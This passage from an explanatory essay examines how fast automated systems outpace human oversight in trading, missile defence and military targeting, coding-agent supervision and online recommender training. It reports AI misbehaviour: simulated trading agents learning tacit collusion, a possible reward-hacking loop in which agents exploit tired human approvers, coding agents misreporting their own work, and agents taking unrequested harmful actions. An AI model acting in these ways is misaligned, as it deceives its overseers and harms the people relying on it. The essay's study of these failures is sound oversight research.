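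Disconnecting the router earlier would have limited the loss even if nobody understood the fault. The engineers instead tried to diagnose it and made a mistaken repair, so a faster reaction would not necessarily have helped. A program could have stopped the trading without a diagnosis, either by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it or by blocking new orders once the firm passed a fixed limit. Knight already had such an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies. It had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when test data left in a live system cost it nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that system without reviewing the others.

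### Halts and price bands

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began to halt single stocks automatically. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes. Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced these halts with price bands. For most large companies, they don't allow trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, so a single mistyped order no longer stops trading in a stock.

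Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. They are much less useful against an error like Knight's, which moved prices by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks. They can also cause trouble when many stocks hit them at once. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the US market had 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds. Traders struggled to price a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, and to price the shares while the fund was halted.

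In the United States, a market-wide halt stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% triggered halts four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded a year later that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though it had no similar day without a halt to compare them with.

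In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5% and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. The thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before the second halt. The rule closed the market early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended it within a week.

The length of a pause determines who can use it, and only programs could use the five-second pause in 2010. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the two regulators thought such a short pause might not be enough after major news. Kirilenko and colleagues still favour short pauses, provided that trading resumes with an auction that gathers everyone's orders before setting a price.

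### Delays and batch auctions

Some exchanges have tried to reduce the advantage of speed by delaying orders. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 61-kilometre coil of fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds and gives the exchange time to adjust certain orders to the latest prices before a faster trader can exploit them. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha imposed a delay of a few milliseconds on traders who accepted offers but exempted some of those who made them. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that this delay helped the firms making offers on that exchange but raised costs elsewhere. Regulators have had to rule on several such proposals, and Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators have reached no broad agreement on what to allow.

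Budish and colleagues would go further and replace continuous trading with batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all orders from each interval and match them at a single price. A trader 10 microseconds faster than a rival would then benefit only if news arrived too late for the rival to respond before the deadline but not too late for the faster trader. If news arrives at random times, that happens about once in 10,000 auctions. If several fast traders responded in time, the order with the best price would win, rather than the earliest one. In a letter to the CFTC, they also argued that market makers would offer more shares under this system, which should make sudden crashes less likely.

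Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They calculated this from London data, without a trial, by comparing the races' profits (about 0.0053% of all other trading) with the typical gap between buying and selling prices (just over 0.03%). At least one large market, the Taiwan Stock Exchange, matched orders in batches for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

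Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would still leave decisions to machines, because a person can't approve a trade that quickly, but they would remove most of the reward for making the machines faster. The interval would apply to every firm on the exchange, although traders could still move to a faster exchange.

### Algorithms that learn

Trading programs that learn from their own results create a different difficulty. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) placed several in a simulated market and trained them by reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The programs did not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and all of them earned more as a result.

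The trading programs learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. In some markets, they traded cautiously while prices looked normal and aggressively for a while after an unusual price movement, which reduced the profits of any program that had abandoned the cautious strategy. In noisier markets, the cause was a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive strategy that lost money through bad luck received a low score, so the program stopped trying it before it had enough results to show that the strategy was profitable on average.

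Price bands and trading halts would not detect either pattern, because they respond to sudden price movements and this behaviour produces none. Regulators would have to look for it in weeks or months of records, and would find no agreement between the firms to prosecute. The result comes from a simulation with fairly simple learners, so it doesn't establish that real trading firms' programs behave this way.

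### What people still control

People no longer approve individual trades in the fastest markets, but they still choose the strategies and limits and decide when to switch a program on. The fund company's staff chose a 9% rule that ignored price. Exchange officials set the width of the price bands, and when a firm halts its own trading, its staff decide whether to resume.

A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 also requires US brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit, before a trade happens. Chief executives must certify these controls every year. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the loss, after internal reviews that had never covered the possibility of a router malfunction.

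## Missile defence and targeting: seconds to approve or stop

Armed forces were early to automate the decision to fire in missile defence, because commanders cannot extend the time they have to stop an incoming missile. Like most trading algorithms, the software did not learn from its own shots.

### Why missile defence came first

Iraq's Al Hussein ballistic missiles took six to seven minutes to arrive, and its Al Samoud missiles took three to four (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004). The crew of a Patriot battery, the US Army's main ground-based defence against such missiles, can use only a small part of that time, because the radar first has to detect and track the missile, and the interceptor must reach it while it is still high enough to destroy safely. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had followed Patriot for more than 35 years, considers the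 process too complex and too short for a person to take part in every step (*Patriot Wars*).

Ships have even less time. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in about 30. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence, is effective only over roughly the final 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile covers in five seconds. If several missiles arrive together, the crew must also divide its attention among them.

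### What happens if nobody acts

These systems offer several levels of automation, although the names vary.

| Mode | What the crew does | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Chooses the target and gives the order to fire | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Approves a target that the computer has found and classified | No shot |
| Supervised automatic | Watches and can stop the engagement | The system fires |

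In the first two modes a person is in the loop and must approve each shot. In the third, a person is on the loop and can only stop one. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, have both had an automatic mode since the 1980s. When a crew has only five seconds, the ability to stop a shot is of little use unless they already suspect a mistake.

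American officers often describe such decisions using Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd argued that whoever completes the cycle faster can confront an opponent with new problems before the opponent has dealt with the old ones. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that automation is reducing the cycle to "predict-act", in which a person sets in advance the confidence level the computer's prediction must reach before it fires, instead of deciding whether to fire. One reader objected that Boyd put orientation, the continuous work of revising one's picture of the situation, at the centre of the cycle. A computer that classifies objects faster only improves observation and may leave that work undone.

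Patriot's history supports the objection. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot shared lower airspace with friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it because it appeared to succeed.

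### The Patriot deaths of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

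The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and British investigators thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The British investigators put the crew's decision time at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. In ten seconds, the crew could do little more than trust the screen. A minute might have been enough to ask headquarters about friendly aircraft, though asking was difficult because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and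 the crew had to relay messages by radio through a neighbouring battery. Waiting alone might have saved the Tornado, since the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Commanders still wanted a second look before any further shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

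That safeguard failed on 2 April. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the headquarters all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each became more confident after hearing from the others, and the headquarters ordered the launch. People had time to intervene in both accounts, but in Hawley's the officer did not realise that the order amounted to permission to fire, and in Central Command's the crews treated a shared mistake as independent confirmation.

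The number of friendly flights made such mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A system that recognised every missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 would still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Two of the 11 actual engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. Yet the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

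Patriot also did the job the Army had automated it to do. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. Slower approval would have put that result at risk. After the second incident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles arrived, so the restriction's effect on the defence was never tested.

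Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing in July 2003 recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding isolated batteries. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, along with better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army later revised the software, added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in a 2006 test of the new software, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still common. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

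### AI-assisted targeting

An attacker usually controls the pace more than a defender does. The main US targeting software, Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, and suggests targets and ways to strike them. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 soldiers using it could, by 2022, do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

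The number of targets has risen just as sharply. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that the pace was 300 to 500 a day after three weeks and that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days.

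None of these counts measures how long anyone spent approving a target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams work in parallel, and planners can prepare targets long before a war. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that one goal for Maven was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That allows 3.6 seconds per decision if one person takes them in turn, or three minutes if 50 officers share them.

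The fastest steps involve moving information. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Passing a target between units takes less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. Planning a day's air missions, by contrast, still takes 72 hours.

The approvals of about 20 seconds mentioned earlier were for targets in Gaza marked as suspected militants by Lavender, an Israeli system. Intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they often used the time only to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

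Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). A Pentagon official described the aim as finding and striking targets faster (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026). The Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

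A person can keep the final decision and still be unable to make it well. Manson says the process before approval now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations, which have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, a longer review would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to consult a newer source. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on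 reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the results afterwards matters most. Without that check, the same false assumption can go into the next day's target list.

Finding targets faster doesn't require deciding faster whether to strike them. A team that finds a target in ten minutes instead of ten hours could spend an extra hour checking it and still finish much sooner. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that US forces had hit most of the targets on their list, but the war was still going on in November.

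### Two automated sides

White's greatest worry is a "flash war" between two nuclear powers. In this scenario, a faulty sensor or a deliberate deception causes one side's system to falsely detect an incoming attack and act first. The other side's system detects this action and responds automatically, so both sides are fighting before their leaders know a crisis has begun.

No such war has happened, so the argument rests on analogy and war games. White compares it to the 2010 flash crash. The comparison understates the danger because a futures exchange could halt trading for everyone, while nobody can halt two hostile armies. It also overstates the danger, because automatic fire today is mostly short-range defence. An interceptor that chases a false track may kill friendly aircrew, as in 2003, but it is unlikely to trigger a response from the enemy's systems. White's scenario requires automated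 attacks as well. In a RAND Corporation war game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, though a game can't show how likely this would be in a real crisis.

Faster defence can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes six minutes to arrive. If staff need four minutes to identify it and predict where it will land, leaders have two minutes to decide, but if software does this in ten seconds, they have almost six. Leaders who expect the interceptors to work can wait to see whether they do before deciding whether to retaliate. This benefit disappears if leaders use the time saved to strike sooner, which also leaves the other side less time.

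White proposes making restraint the default response to uncertainty. Commanders would require near-certainty before a system could act in an ambiguous crisis, but accept less certainty when defending against a fast attack. They would also order random checks in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a computer's plan. Each side could adopt these limits without the other's agreement, but might fear that they would put it at a disadvantage.

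### Rules on human judgement

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. A Defense Department directive, last revised in 2023, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle, as long as those systems do not select people as targets.

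Hawley's experience with an older requirement for "positive human control" suggests that such requirements may be easy to meet. Nobody clearly defined the phrase, and the military often considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the controls. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports similar concerns from a September hearing in Washington.

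US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the understanding broadly as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and more narrowly as requiring a person's involvement before any "major military operation". The Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions only a general aim of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points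 out.

The narrower version would change little. The Iran campaign would satisfy it because Trump ordered the operation, no matter how briefly officers examined each target. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably satisfy it too, since a single interception is not a major operation. The broader version would prohibit automatic mode, unless "involved" includes a person who can only stop the shot.

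## People who supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs software for a programmer. Its supervisor can usually make it wait while they read what it is about to do and, unlike someone stopping a missile or competing with another trader, doesn't have to keep up with an opponent. If these supervisors also stop checking, an opponent's speed can't be the reason.

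### Where a person can step in

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair an export button that produces empty files. The model plans a first step and outputs a request to open the relevant file. A surrounding program, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then requests an edit and a test run. After an error message, it requests another edit, and it continues this way until it outputs a final report. Each round of planning, acting and observing is one decision cycle and often lasts only seconds.

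The programmer can approve or reject the plan before work starts. The harness can also hold each action until they approve it, which puts them in the loop. Otherwise, they can watch and interrupt, or judge the finished code later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

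### Longer runs and fewer approvals

The largest study of this supervision, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), draws on millions of interactions. It measures turns, which run from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Two smaller datasets allow a comparison. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs, and Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies that buy Jellyfish's analytics software.

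| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Nearly 18,000 sessions (figures below are for Claude Code) | Claude Code sessions at client companies |
| Period | Autumn 2025 to early 2026 | Eight months to September 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute or less |
| One turn in 1,000 lasts longer than | 45 minutes (January 2026) | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |
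| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 4.5% | Not separable from other input |

The samples differ too much to show a trend across them, but there is one within Anthropic's data. The median turn length hardly changed, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 in early January. It then fell to about 42 as the number of users doubled. Some of the longest turns contain little work. Jellyfish found an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

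Users also give fewer manual approvals as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. The comparison covers people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was running about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

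Interruptions are only a rough measure of vigilance, because users interrupt for different reasons. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Most objections also come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected, rejected or reported a failure in the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted it.

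People supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among Anthropic's business customers and other developers who build on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

### Attention that fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. The operator then gets less practice but still has to handle the hardest moments. Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable.

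In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little. They found it mainly where other tasks competed for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices were prone to it, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Attending to other tasks is often sensible, since a system that has been right a hundred times will probably be right again, but it leaves the system unwatched when it fails.

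Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people with at least basic programming skills. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the visible checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and participants moved on only when they were satisfied. They fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the checks missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

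Participants who succeeded on a task with a silent fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on it, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed the fault, though repairing a fault also takes time. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Participants seemed to be more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the open failure and the silent fault. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

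Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, but frequent use of coding agents made no measurable difference. This matters for Anthropic's finding about experienced users, because that study measures experience by the number of sessions, and someone can become fluent with the tool without getting better at finding its mistakes. One of the regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said their coding skills were getting rusty, as Bainbridge would have expected.

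### Requests faster than anyone reads them

Supervision can also fail while people answer every request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt leads to around ten actions on average. Suppose the agent takes 45 seconds to carry out ten actions and requests approval for each one, and the user needs 10 seconds to read each request. The turn lasts 145 seconds, and the agent spends more than two-thirds of it waiting. No backlog builds up, because the agent stops until it has an answer, but a user running two such agents side by side would be reading requests continuously.

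Users have found ways to avoid reviewing coding agents' permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with approvals switched off. In a screening survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make the requests go away.

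Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people stop a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for replacing these requests. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. That is a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because they had nothing at stake at the beginning either.

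Even a careful user may not be able to judge an agent's request for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in commercial products show only a one-line raw command. A request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the program to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

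Deadlines add to the problem. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated that the tools saved the one-hour group 45% of the steps they would have needed without AI, and the four-hour group 31%. The one-hour group also used the AI's output unchanged more often. Some people relied heavily on AI and still understood their program well, because they had used the tool to learn. The one-hour group's greater reliance on AI therefore doesn't establish that they missed more errors.

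*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in pathology. Time pressure raised the average reliance on the AI's advice among 28 participants from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Participants with more professional experience relied on the advice less.

To address approval fatigue, Anthropic has run new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode" since 14 August 2026, unless the user chose otherwise. In this mode, a second program checks each action instead of the user and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In the company's own test, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The fourth step in the argument about shrinking cycles was that organisations reduce human review. Anthropic did this openly, after that review had already become weak. It still recommends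 that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a careless approval may affect the agent's next version as well as the current project. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by what users do. If they count an approval as a success, a tired reviewer's approval rewards the agent as much as a careful reviewer's. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny, which would be a form of reward hacking that exploits the reviewer.

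Figures from Anthropic's experiment suggest how weak the signal might become. Suppose training gives one point for each approved action, and reviewers approve every safe command. Early in a session they also approve 83% of the dangerous ones, so a safe command earns 0.17 points more on average than a dangerous one. After 50 requests they approve 95%, and the advantage shrinks to 0.05. If a more reassuring explanation raised approval of a dangerous command by even a few percentage points, it could cancel most of that advantage.

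Researchers have observed parts of this loop but not all of it. The experiments above document careless approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer and trust models that agree with them, but they call the loop itself "potential" and give no case in which hurried approvals of an agent's actions were shown to change a later model.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. It looked for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. These episodes became rarer overall, but a growing share of them involved agents reporting inaccurately on their own work. Training on weak approvals could produce that pattern, but so could faster progress on other kinds of failure, and the study did not examine how the models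 were trained.

Developers can also keep approvals out of training, or give them little weight. Much of the training for coding agents rewards code for passing automatic tests, which don't depend on anyone's attention. Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals only after checking them against independent measures of how well people were reviewing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives a similar warning about permission systems that adapt to each user. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or short of time. A system that treated those clicks as a preference would ask for permission less and less often, even if the underlying model were never retrained.

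### Judging results instead of steps

The same data can be read more favourably. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are monitoring actively. Similarly, a manager who trusts an engineer doesn't approve every line they type. On this view, a person needs to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

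Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests, so the same people can be demanding when the question is worth their time. They may, however, reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a danger. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, and succeeded more often. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

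The stakes are usually modest, too. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface are irreversible. In Tang and colleagues' data, about 90% of the failures made extra work for developers or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. But the study counts only failures that a developer noticed and objected to, so it would not include silent faults like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

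This gap is the main weakness of judging results. A reviewer can catch a fault only if the result reveals it, and the reviewer's first source is often the agent's own report. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 23% of the episodes they identified. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents present their work in a form suited to the task, such as a picture of a finished web page or a summary of how a program treats missing data. That would help with visible faults, but a picture of a web page would not show a security hole.

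Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept rose from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to over half in recent months. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code from these sessions, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. Weaker supervision may not fully explain the difference, because people may choose to let agents write nearly all the code in projects where security matters less.

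### Telling delegation from loss of control

Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which approval and interruption rates don't measure. For example, two users might each interrupt nine turns out of a hundred when ten of the hundred are going wrong. If one watches closely and the other interrupts at random, the first might stop five of the bad turns and the second about one. A useful study would therefore also have to establish which turns were going wrong and whether the user stepped in before any damage was done.

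Planted errors can supply that information. Reid and colleagues recommended them for review queues, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for agents' output. Users who skip individual approvals are delegating if they catch as many serious faults in the finished work as users who approve each step, and catch them in time to undo the harm. They are losing control if they catch fewer and feel just as confident. Companies could also track whether people spend longer reviewing more complex work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to rate employees.

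Anthropic has published one comparison of manual approval and auto mode based on harm. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This suggests that approving every step is no safer than auto mode, but users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the rates apply only to flagged sessions. Randomly assigning similar users to one mode or the other would give a clearer answer.

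*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for teams that want to stop reviewing some type of task altogether. A team that can accept an error rate of *q* should first complete about 3/*q* careful audits without finding an error. For a rate of 1%, that means 300 audits, because an agent that made errors in 1% of tasks would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. The result may not hold for the next version of the agent, so a team whose agent changes every month would have to finish all 300 well within the month to benefit.

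## Recommendation systems that learn from users within minutes

Recommendation systems, which choose the videos, songs and advertisements that people see online, can change every minute, whereas trading algorithms, missile defences and coding agents run unchanged until someone installs a new version. Recommendation systems therefore not only make decisions faster than people can respond, but also update faster than people can respond.

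*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system in detail. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, developed it and uses it in a recommendation service for other businesses.

### From a like to a changed model

Suppose a user likes a cooking video. The like reaches the model in five steps.

1. A server ranks videos for the user and logs the data behind the ranking under a key for that request.
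2. The user likes one of the videos, and the system logs the like under the same key.
3. A program called the joiner matches the two records. The like alone would be useless, because the model has to learn which data should have predicted it.
4. A training machine reads the matched record, compares the model's prediction with what the user did, and slightly adjusts the training copy of the model.
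5. About once a minute, the system copies the latest changes to the servers that rank content, and the next request uses them.

Monolith can also store the matched records and train on them later in a large batch, which is the older method. Engineers still use batch training when they redesign a model and have to retrain it on past data.

The whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute. Nearly all of it is embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a single user, video or other item. A like changes the embeddings of the user and the video but not millions of others. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, the system has to copy only about 400 megabytes.

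The rest of the model combines the embeddings into a prediction. Every training step adjusts this part, but it changes slowly because it learns from everyone's behaviour. Monolith copies it to the ranking servers once a day, when traffic is lowest, so they use minute-old embeddings with other weights that may be a day old. Liu and colleagues noticed no loss of quality from the mismatch.

### What each shortening gains

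To measure how much frequent updates help, Liu and colleagues used seven days of public data on advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and split the other two into slices. The model predicted the clicks in each slice in turn, then trained on that slice. Using 10, 50 or 100 slices simulated updates about every five hours, every hour or every 30 minutes. They compared the results with those of a model trained in one batch.

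Each score below is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

| Time between updates | Online training | Batch training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
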